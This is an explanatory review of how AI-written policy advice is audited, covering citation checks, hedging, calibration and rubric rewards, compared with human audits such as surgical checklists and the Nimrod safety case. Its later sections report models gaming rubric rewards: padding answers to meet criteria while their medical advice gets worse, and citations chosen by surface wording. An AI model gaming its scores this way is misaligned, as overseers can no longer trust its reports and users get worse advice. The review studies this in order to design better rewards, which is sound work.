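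Invented citations are also hard to count. In a sample of 50 citations, the database search agreed with Naboulsi's labels only 46% of the time, partly because it couldn't distinguish a work that didn't exist from one that the databases didn't cover. Adding the language model raised agreement to 96%, but most of those citations were real. On a later sample with more inventions, the combined method was right about 72% of the time, and it usually erred by calling a real citation invented. Naboulsi labelled every sample alone, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed. The differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates. Even an exact-sounding audit rule like "every cited document exists" could penalise a fair number of honest references if software enforces it.

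Naser (2026) reports in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* that models invented 11.4% to 56.8% of their citations, depending on the model, the field and the prompt. With a simple filter that kept only works cited by at least three models, 95.6% of citations were accurate, presumably because different models rarely invent the same paper. That figure would probably not hold if developers trained several models to agree on their references.

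### Sources that the answer didn't depend on

Opening the cited documents catches invented sources and sources that don't support the claim, but it can't catch sources the model cited without using. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) measures these with a refined version of a test from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A model answers a question from five passages and gives one citation per sentence. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of its sentences into a passage it didn't cite, then ask the question again. A model that cites by meaning should keep its original citation, because the original passage is still there.

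In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of the sentences tested on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan compared this model with three search agents that other teams had trained from it using rewards for correct answers. None of the agents did detectably better, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. The study could detect an improvement of about seven points, so it rules out a large benefit but not a small one. One would expect little improvement, because the reward never depends on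 which passage the agent cites.

Citing the altered passage might instead count as following instructions, since the prompt told the models to answer only from the passages and the copied words do appear in that one. Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked individual cases by hand to see how often this applies. They also gave every model the same five passages, whereas the agents had learned to run their own searches.

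A source that the model cited but didn't use can still help the memo's reader. If an evaluation shows that retraining raised employment, it supports that claim even if the model found it after making the claim. But the reader can't conclude that the evidence shaped the recommendation. A model that decides to recommend funding the programme and then looks for studies that agree may pass over several that don't, and every citation in its memo could still be accurate. Proof-of-Use, one of the scoring rules discussed later, is meant to address this problem.

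### What a hedge indicates

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied the hedges that models produce without being asked. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, both in complete form and with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters marked whether each answer was correct and whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

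Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge did indicate a higher risk of error. But the figures imply that only about one answer in six was hedged, and that three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

AUROC measures how well hedging separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability of correctly identifying the wrong answer in a random pair of one wrong and one right answer by choosing the more hedged one, with a coin toss for ties. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In this study, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. In about 22% of such pairs, only the wrong answer has a hedge, and in 8% only the right one does. The other 70% are ties, and the coin toss gets half of them right, so the AUROC is 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57. Sadi and colleagues used three levels of confidence instead of two and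 found 0.56.

Hedges were no better as a sign that a model was guessing. A model that answers the shortened question has to guess which chief the question refers to, and the models' answers to such questions were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. They hedged their wrong answers about as often in both cases (27.3% for shortened questions and 22.3% for complete ones, a difference that could be chance). These figures depend on a late correction, in which the researchers relabelled 247 replies with help from an AI system because the raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers.

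The models may contain more information about their errors than their wording reveals. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model, and it distinguished invented citations from real ones with an AUROC of 0.89 on questions the classifier hadn't seen. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the same citations. Naboulsi claims only that the model's activity contains a signal correlated with invention, not that the model knows which references are fake.

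### Rewarding a hedge or rewarding calibration

The memo's rubric asks for confidence levels because readers want to know which predictions to rely on, but a judge that checks only for a percentage gives any percentage the same credit. Suppose half of a memo's predictions come true 90% of the time, the other half 40% of the time, and the model can tell which are which. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

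| Confidence stated in the memo | Credit for presence | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for every prediction | Full | 0.230 |
| 65% for every prediction | Full | 0.228 |
| 90% or 40%, as appropriate | Full | 0.165 |

Rewarding a model only for stating a confidence level does not favour the last row. If a stock phrase is easier to produce, the confidence levels may become boilerplate, like the cautions in company filings. Training on the Brier penalty does favour the last row, because the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability is the true one.

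The middle row shows that calibration isn't enough either. Events given a 65% chance in the memo happen 65% of the time, so the memo is perfectly calibrated, but the reader can't tell which predictions are shaky. An audit that tested only whether predictions at 70% came true 70% of the time would miss this problem.

The Brier penalty requires known outcomes, which a five-year employment forecast won't have in time for training. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by matching hedges to how consistently a model answers. Its method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, samples ten answers to each question and measures how often the others contradict each one. A second model then adds a hedge to the answer, such as "likely" when 55% to 70% of the others are compatible with it. The original model learns to imitate the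 rewritten answers, without a reward.

Eikema and colleagues scored the match between wording and consistency from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are unrelated. A 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 scored 0.52 before training and 0.78 afterwards. Asking it to express uncertainty instead of training it gave a score of 0.58. Training lowered its accuracy on the same questions from 23.6% to 21.9%. The improvement in matching carried over to two other sets of trivia questions.

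This suggests that models can learn hedges that reflect how consistently they give an answer, though a consistent answer can still be wrong. A model that gives the same employment forecast ten times would call it certain, however poor the forecast. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong, and they tested it only on short factual questions. If a developer used the same measure as a reward, a model could game it by repeating its mistakes more consistently.

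The meaning of a hedge may also change with the subject. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured the average consistency behind each hedging phrase for 13 models on 11 sets of tasks, to see whether a model uses a word like "perhaps" steadily, even if in its own way. Within one set of tasks, a phrase's average predicted the model's confidence with an error of about 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On other tasks the error was between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different phrases were close together. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of that agreement came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging at all. A minister might therefore learn something from whether a memo hedges a claim, but very little from whether it uses "likely" or "possibly".

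### Assumptions that matter

The models rarely stated their assumptions unprompted when given the shortened questions. They asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. They answered the other 471 times, but they named the missing detail they had assumed, or pointed out that something was missing, in only 27 of those answers (5.7%). Sadi and colleagues found these 27 by searching for fixed phrases, so they may have missed a few.

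*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) warns that when a request is vague, AI agents that research a question and write a report may return a well-cited answer to a broader or different question, usually without signalling that they lacked information. For example, if a government forgot to say that most of the affected workers were shop assistants in their fifties, it might receive an excellent review of how to retrain young miners, and every source in it could pass inspection.

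Rewarding models for stating their assumptions seems an obvious remedy, but no published experiment appears to have rewarded a model for listing the assumptions behind its advice and then tested the lists. The closest is *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to list the possible meanings of a request, with an answer for each. When a request had several valid answers, the reward was recall, the share of those answers that the model covered. When it had only one, the reward was precision, which falls with each unnecessary alternative.

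On follow-up questions about short texts, the trained model covered every valid answer to 61.0% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 45.5% for the untrained model given the same instructions. But its precision on unambiguous questions only went from 40.6% to 40.7%, so more than half of its answers to those questions were still wrong. It also learned to write "The question is ambiguous" as an interpretation more often than it needed to, sometimes with "Unknown" as the answer. This looks like a stated assumption but doesn't tell the reader which meaning the model assumed.

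The same method worked much better on requests for database queries. In "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", for instance, the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Precision on unambiguous requests rose from 18.8% to 74.7%. Saparina and Lapata think one reason is that they could run each query and check whether it returned the right result, whereas the reward for the text questions depended on overlapping words. A memo's assumptions are more like the text questions in this respect.

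A reward for stating assumptions also needs a way to tell important ones from padding. An assumption is load-bearing if some plausible alternative to it would change the recommendation. Suppose the retraining programme has 1,000 places at £4,000 each, so it costs £4 million. The memo predicts that 600 participants will find work, assumes that 400 of them would have done so anyway, and values each extra job at £25,000. The benefit is 200 × £25,000, or £5 million, and the memo recommends funding. If 450 would have found work anyway, the benefit falls to £3.75 million and the recommendation should reverse. The assumption of 400 is therefore load-bearing, and the break-even figure is 440. An assumption that courses begin in September isn't load-bearing if a January start would leave the costs and benefits about the same. The alternative has to be plausible because otherwise the definition would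 also cover assumptions that don't need stating, such as that the government will still exist in five years.

A memo that listed the start date, the currency and the length of the courses would satisfy the wording of "states its main assumptions" without mentioning the 400. A grader can test the listed assumptions by changing them one at a time and reworking the advice, but this won't reveal any that the memo left out. Saparina and Lapata could reward recall because annotators had already supplied the valid answers. To do the same for advice, experts would have to write down in advance the assumptions that the advice in each training memo depends on. A model could then lose credit both for omitting the 400 and for hiding it among twenty assumptions that don't affect the advice.

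## Process audits in medicine, aviation, finance and science

In four well-documented cases outside AI, a rule required people to follow a process or they promised to follow one, and they recorded that they had done so or would. Someone later compared the record with what they did. The surgical and aviation cases also show what happened to people whose safety depended on the process, an outcome no training experiment has yet measured.

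### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization (WHO) designed its surgical safety checklist to make operating teams talk to each other at three points. Before the anaesthetic, they confirm the patient's identity, the site of the operation and risks such as allergies. Just before the first cut, they introduce themselves, confirm the procedure and raise any concerns. Before the patient leaves the room, they count the instruments and discuss recovery. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the 19-item list in eight hospitals, from Toronto and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. The complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

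Thousands of hospitals soon adopted the list or showed interest in it. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one, beginning in July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before the change and the three months after it. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both differences could be due to chance. The study covered more than 200,000 operations, enough to rule out a halving of deaths like the pilot's, but not a fall of up to a fifth.

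After June 2010, the reported rate of checklist use across the province never fell below 98%. Urbach and colleagues suggest that staff may not have used the list properly, since Ontario required no team training. They also suggest that the pilot may have exaggerated the benefit, because people often work better when they know that researchers are watching. Ontario's operations were also less dangerous to begin with, and about 60% were day surgery, so there were fewer deaths to prevent.

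People who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada wrote in Longwoods, a publisher of health policy journals, that the study's methods and conclusions troubled them. Urbach and colleagues found similar results when they compared longer and shorter periods, which weakens the possible objection that new habits need more than a few months to form.

Interviews suggest how a hospital could report 98% compliance without the checklist changing much. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said that teams went through the list incompletely, and several said that staff marked it complete when it wasn't. An Ontario surgeon said nurses were "biased to mark it complete" because a manager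 would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. A surgeon in British Columbia said staff treated the whole list as complete if they had done part of it. Training judges often made the same mistake in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Only about one in eighteen of the invited clinicians took part, so the interviews can't show how often any of this happened.

At a hospital in Adelaide, patients' notes showed 100% compliance with the surgical safety checklist, while observers in the operating theatres recorded 3.5% (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021, *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*). The tick appeared in every set of notes, so it had a likelihood ratio of 1 and gave no information about which patients had received the checks. The hospital replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, coached staff and adjusted the procedure in response to their comments.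 Observed compliance then rose to 63%.

A gap as large as Adelaide's is probably rare, but Gagliardi and colleagues cite several studies in which recorded compliance was well above what observers saw. Colorado hospitals reported that using the list was standard practice, but a statewide survey indicated otherwise, so Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) sent trained observers to ten of them for *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review that covers 13 studies of compliance, found that teams started the list in more than 90% of operations. Completion rates varied widely, and teams performed the final stage less than half the time. A record of whether a team "used the checklist" can therefore be roughly true and still omit most of what an auditor would want to know.

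Direct observation also has limits. Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013) watched 100 operations at one of the WHO's pilot hospitals and 100 at a similar nearby hospital that had introduced the checklist independently (*A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*).

| Stage of the checklist | Teams that performed it, pilot hospital | Teams that performed it, neighbouring hospital |
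|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | 96% | 31% |
| Before the first cut | 99% | 48% |
| Before the patient leaves | 22% | 9% |

An auditor who counted completed stages would have ranked the pilot hospital far ahead. But at the first two stages, two or more of the professional groups in the room took part more often at the neighbouring hospital. Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses shared the job of leading the checks there, while nurses led them alone at the pilot hospital. Since the checklist is meant to make teams communicate, even observed completion is partly a formality.

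The checklist may still be useful. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff completed the whole list in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Compared with the period before, the odds of death were 0.23 times as high for patients whose teams completed the whole list, but no lower for those whose teams completed part of it (odds ratio 1.16) or none (1.57). Much of that difference probably arose because teams have less time for the list in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die. Gagliardi and colleagues cite better evidence, a review of 20 studies in which hospitals that followed the list more closely were more likely to reduce complications.

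Supporters of the checklist agree that how hospitals introduce it matters. *Checking In On The Checklist*, a report by the surgical safety charity Lifebox, recommends that staff help adapt the list to local conditions. But adaptation carries a risk, as Gagliardi and colleagues found that some hospitals had removed the moments at which the team was meant to talk.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a piece of equipment is safe for a particular use. Auditing one is the closest human parallel to auditing a memo's reasoning, because the auditor has to judge an argument about events that may never happen. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. The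 Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had finished its safety case the previous year, after nearly four years of work that cost over £400,000.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of his two-year inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave calls the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. In a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he says that it left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel could reach hot pipes. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had contributed to the safety case, and few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation.

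The inquiry found that BAE Systems "deliberately did not disclose to its customer the scale of the hazard", The Independent reported. But many of the failures did not require deceit. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, quotes the inquiry's finding that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The officer who signed off the case had failed to check or query it.

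Haddon-Cave lists a dozen faults in military safety cases, several of which also appear in memos. Consultants wrote at great length, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, much as a memo can hide an assumption its conclusion depends on among ones that don't matter. Authors set out to argue that the equipment was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. The audits tended to examine the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, saying that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

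A better audit of the Nimrod could have been done from the paperwork, without an observer on the aircraft. The paperwork recorded the open risks alongside vague recommendations for further work, and an engineer who read it sceptically could have asked why the risks were still open. In Adelaide, nobody could have found the problem by reading the forms more carefully.

Pennington, a bacteriologist who chaired an inquiry into a 2005 outbreak of *E. coli* in South Wales, describes a similar case from food safety. The butcher responsible had a written hygiene plan in which meat cooled at physically impossible speeds, and the officials who inspected his business didn't notice.

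Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but changing who writes them and what they contain. He would rename them "risk cases", so that writers start from managing risks and don't assume safety. The armed forces and their regulator would write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment, and would keep them short, easy to understand and proportionate to the risks. He also endorsed advice from University of York engineers that writers should argue that the risks are under control and point out where they aren't. In another speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he added that auditors need to be independent and that staff should keep asking questions such as "Can you show me?"

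These proposals are plausible, and the government accepted almost all of the inquiry's recommendations, but accidents like this one are so rare that it is hard to tell whether the changes worked. The evidence for independence is stronger, partly because of an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Cautionary statements about forecasts

US law gives companies a reason to admit uncertainty. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win a lawsuit over a forecast that turned out wrong if the company identified it as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what might cause a different result. Legislators said boilerplate would not be enough. Like the memo's criterion on confidence levels, this protection rewards an author for expressing doubt before anyone knows the outcome.

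*Slayton v. American Express*, which a US appeals court decided in 2010, shows how little information a warning can contain. In 2001, American Express said it expected its losses on high-risk debt to be substantially lower for the rest of the year, but a few months later it took a charge of more than $800 million. It had warned that a decline in the market for such debt could cause further losses. The judges thought this came close to saying that the company would lose money if its investments lost value. They also noted that the wording had stayed the same while the company learned more about the danger. American Express still won, because the law also protects a forecast unless investors can show that the people who made it knew it was false.

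In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard studied what companies usually write when warning of risks in their annual reports, both when the warnings were voluntary and after the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, made them compulsory in 2005. In the voluntary period, companies at greater risk of being sued described more risks, revised the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. Their warnings also revealed more about how risky the companies were than other companies' warnings did.

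After the change, the warnings of companies at high risk of lawsuits were no longer more informative than the rest. Critics of rewarded checks might expect this, since a careful warning stopped setting companies apart once everyone had to supply one. But the gap closed partly because companies at lower risk improved their warnings, which is closer to the view that a saturated check may have done its job. The findings for the voluntary period also fit the economics of inspection, since companies wrote more useful warnings when an empty one carried more legal risk.

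Nelson and Pritchard's measure of annual revision suggests a quick test for the retraining memo. If a model lists nearly the same assumptions and risks in memos on retraining, flood defences and hospital staffing, the list is probably boilerplate. Researchers can compare thousands of memos this way without waiting to see whether the forecasts come true, although a model trained to pass the test could learn to vary the wording.

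### Data on request

Scientists can support a paper by letting others reanalyse its data, so many journals ask authors to state whether they will share it. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) examined 3,556 articles and found a statement in all but 140. The most common statement, at 42%, was that the data were available on reasonable request.

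The researchers then requested the data from 1,792 manuscripts whose authors had said they would share it. Only 6.8% supplied it, and the rest declined or didn't reply. Gabelica and colleagues conclude that authors who promise to share data do so no more often than those who make no statement. The researchers contacted only people who had made the promise, so that comparison must rest on other studies, but the low rate is striking without it.

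Some authors gave mostly ordinary reasons for not sharing their data. The Publication Plan's *The reality of data sharing behaviour* (2022) reports that they had no consent or ethical approval to share, had left the project or institution, or had misplaced the files. Some may have sincerely meant to share when they promised to. The promise took no effort to make, and the journal had already accepted the paper by the time anyone asked for the data.

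A promise to publish data openly is easier to check than an offer to send it on request, because a reader can look for the files. Yet Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* cites an analysis of 7,750 biomedical papers from 2015 to 2020 in which 9% included a pledge to make all their data public but only 3% made it public. The same article quotes researchers who call monitoring "almost non-existent" at most journals, so being easy to check made little difference.

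The equivalent in the retraining memo would be a sentence offering to provide the calculations behind the employment forecast on request. A scientist who agrees to such a request has to find files that already exist, but a language model can write plausible calculations afterwards, even if the forecast wasn't based on any. A minister would therefore learn more from seeing the calculations in the memo itself.

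### Formal compliance and daily practice

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, offers an explanation for why such gaps last even when few people intend to deceive anyone. Meyer and Rowan argue that many organisations adopt procedures because outsiders consider them proper, whether or not the procedures help with the work. Doing so brings the organisations money and legitimacy. This matters most where results are hard to measure, as in schools and hospitals, because reviewers there look at whether an organisation is run the way such organisations should be.

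Approved procedures often get in the way of daily work. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations respond by "decoupling" the two, keeping the procedures on paper while staff do the work as they see fit. Everyone involved assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith, and inspections stay ceremonial because close ones would expose the gap. This description fits well both a nurse who marks the checklist complete so that an operation can go ahead and a journal that prints a data statement but never checks it.

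Decoupling can be fairly harmless because the actual work continues regardless. Adelaide's surgeons presumably operated about as skilfully on days when nobody read the list aloud. The Nimrod case was different because its safety case was supposed to be the work of thinking about what might go wrong, and nobody was doing that work properly elsewhere. The retraining memo has the same problem if it contains the only reasoning that was done.

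Michael Power, an accounting professor, extended this account to auditing itself in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argues that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's own systems of control rather than the work those systems control. Haddon-Cave found this in the audits of military safety cases. Power thinks an audit can also fail by being too effective, through what he calls "colonisation", in which the audit's values spread into the work and displace other aims.

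A small example is the Ontario surgeon who told Gagliardi and colleagues that documentation had "taken away from patient care". In a clearer example, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model trained with the strong judge gave worse answers as it met more criteria. An inspector who compared records with practice would have found nothing wrong with the model.

### What carries over to models

Professional norms are the largest difference between these cases and a training run. A surgeon who skips the checklist still has years of training and wants the patient to live, which limits the harm a false record can do. A model has no comparable safeguard if training rewards only the score, and the score directly changes the behaviour that produces its memo, whereas a hospital's audit leaves most of the surgeon's skill unchanged. However, some of the pressures that distorted the human records would be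 absent. Developers don't have to worry that a model will call a list complete to avoid an awkward conversation with a manager, or trust an aircraft because it has been flying for 30 years, though a model may pick up similar assumptions from human writing.

AI training also involves far more trials than a hospital audit. The median Ontario hospital performed about 650 operations in three months. Each of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs used more than 62,000 prompts, counting repeats, which equals about 24 years of operations at that hospital. Every scored group of answers also adjusts the model, whereas most ticks on a hospital form have no consequence for the person who made them. Shortcuts that would take a profession years to develop could therefore appear within a single run, as the planted features in CHERRL did within a few hundred steps.

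The third difference favours the auditors of models, because a developer can have a judge read every memo that a model writes. Hospitals can't keep an observer in every operating theatre, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that watching takes far more time than reading notes. But a judge that only reads memos is like the Adelaide auditors who went through the patients' notes. In each human case, people exposed the gap by checking something other than the record, or by reading the record with a different question in mind.

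| Record | What exposed the gap | Equivalent check on the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked surgical checklists | Observers in the theatre | Change a source the memo relies on and see whether the advice changes |
| Nimrod safety case | An inquiry into the aircraft and its history of leaks | Ask people who run retraining courses what the memo has missed |
| Warnings in annual reports | Comparison with earlier reports | Compare the risks listed in memos on unrelated subjects |
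| Promises to share data | Requests for the data | Demand the calculations along with the forecast |

The check in the first row is much easier with a model than with people. A developer can give a model the same request twice, once with an evaluation that found retraining effective and once with the result reversed. If the recommendation never changes, the evaluation probably wasn't the reason for it. Nobody can repeat an operation on the same patient with and without the conversation about allergies. The repeated runs that make this experiment easy also let shortcuts spread quickly in training.

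Even an accurate check helps only if someone is willing to act on it. Pennington writes that in 1994 an independent inspector gave the abattoir that later supplied the South Wales butcher a hygiene score of 11 out of 100, the worst ever recorded in Britain. Officials received a recommendation to close the abattoir but let it stay open. In April 2005, five months before the outbreak, the inspector returned and found much the same problems.

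## Scoring rules that are harder to satisfy without doing the work

A developer who finds that a model has learned to pass an audit without doing the work can change the reward and train the model again. Mahmoud and colleagues found that replacing a weak judge with a stronger one reduces undeserved credit, but this leaves the rubric unchanged. Other researchers have changed how the criteria combine into a score, which criteria count at each step, how the reward treats evidence, and what the criteria require. Training scores tend to rise whether or not these changes work, so the useful comparisons come from a judge or answer key that played no part in the reward.

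### Easy points in place of the important one

Under additive scoring, a retraining memo that never estimates how many participants would have found work anyway can recover the lost points with a list of course providers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured what happens when a model learns to do this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the usual weighted sum, using verdicts from Doubao-mini. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from another company, graded the answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on question-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising clinicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

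Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in verbose text. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early in training. When the researchers repeated the training, it fell by about 20 points in the first 50 of 300 steps.

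The results depended heavily on the judge. Scores on the clinicians' criteria fell by 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the independent judge, graded the answers, but by only 8.2 points when Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge, graded the same answers. The coverage gain was 17.7 points under Doubao-lite, about three times the gain under DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians' verdicts was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

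Excessive length alone didn't explain the fall in appropriateness. When the researchers halved the maximum length, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness reached only 27.1. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage was then only 1.8 points above its starting value, so the model had learned little.

### A test that needs no training

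The same researchers could see much of the problem in the reward before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases in ways that resemble what trained models do, and recorded how the training judge's score changed. In the table, "grouped" means that the judge gives credit only when several of the original criteria are met together, and ProRubric is the researchers' own version of that idea. Scores run from 0 to 100.

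| Edit to the answer | Additive | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a risky test that the patient doesn't need | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under additive scoring, naming an item added 7.3 points and deleting the key advice subtracted 0.9, so an answer that did both would score higher overall. The loss is no larger than the change from rewording, which suggests that the judge was barely sensitive to the missing advice. No criterion prohibited the needless test, so recommending it did not lower the score.

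A developer could run this test on the retraining memo in an afternoon by scoring two edited copies. One would omit the estimate that 400 participants would have found work anyway, on which the recommendation depends. The other would add the name of a well-known evaluation without saying what it found. If the addition raised the score by more than the omission lowered it, the developer would need to fix the rubric before any training began.

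The test can still miss problems. In science, naming an item didn't detectably raise the score, because the criteria asked for derivations, yet additive training cut appropriateness there by 11.2 points on a broader measure that the researchers applied to four subjects. Another edit suggests why, since adding correct material that nobody had requested raised the score by 10.8 points in science and 22.7 in medicine. The same edit raised it by 18.9 points in creative and practical writing, but training improved appropriateness there by 16.0 points. The researchers don't know why writing is different, so a scoring rule that rewards extra material is a warning sign but doesn't settle how training will turn out.

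### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric keeps the content of the criteria but changes how they are scored. Before training, a language model sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 items into two to five groups that follow the stages of the work. For a medical emergency, the stages are ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict for each paragraph. Scoring is conjunctive within each group, but the group scores are still added together.

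Suppose one group of the memo's criteria concerns whether the programme would cause the jobs it promises. The model cites an earlier evaluation 90% of the time and forecasts how many participants will find work 90% of the time, but it estimates how many would have found work anyway only 20% of the time. If these successes are independent, the group earns its weight 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 16.2% of the time. The value of improving one criterion is then

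gain per unit of improvement = group's weight × chance that all the other criteria hold

Raising the hard criterion's success rate by ten percentage points earns 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 of the group's weight, while the same improvement in either easy criterion earns 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. Under additive scoring with equal weights, the same improvement in any of the three would earn 0.033. The largest gain therefore comes from improving the hard criterion, the estimate that the memo usually lacks.

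The same formula shows that grouping backfires when the model rarely meets the criteria. If it met each of the three only 20% of the time, improving any one of them would be worth just 0.04 of the group's weight, far less than under additive scoring. The model would then get almost no guidance on how to start. When the researchers merged each whole checklist into a single group, in about two thirds of the sets of answers to the same prompt, every answer received the same reward. The model learns from differences in reward within a set, so it learned nothing from those sets.

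ProRubric also ends each paragraph with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. For the memo, a clause could fail the group if the assumption that decides the recommendation is hidden among ones that don't affect it, however many references the memo adds.

The researchers trained three copies of each medical model from different random starting points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average scores were:

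| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating against the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria in their original wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar decline to what rubrics leave out, but this result shows that part of the decline comes from how criteria are combined. The omissions may explain some of the rest.

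The table supports strict conjunction less than it supports the broader idea that scoring every criterion alone and adding the results is harmful, and the researchers claim only the latter. Asking the judge for one overall rating, without any rewriting, did as well as ProRubric, which fits the earlier finding in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such ratings worked better than adding up verdicts. Giving partial credit for each group also scored 36.3. The 2.3 points from failure clauses are small compared with the variation between runs. In science, however, ProRubric recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 lost points, while grouping the criteria in their original wording, rating the whole list or rewording each criterion recovered at most 3.2. The researchers think that long lists of demanding criteria overburden the judge unless they are first turned into a coherent description.

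ProRubric's 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. After ProRubric training, answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training and 11,700 after additive training. They stayed long because each additional group still adds points and more material helps satisfy it. When judges compared whole answers without a rubric, they disagreed about whether training had helped. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of the pairs on which it reached a stable verdict, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%.

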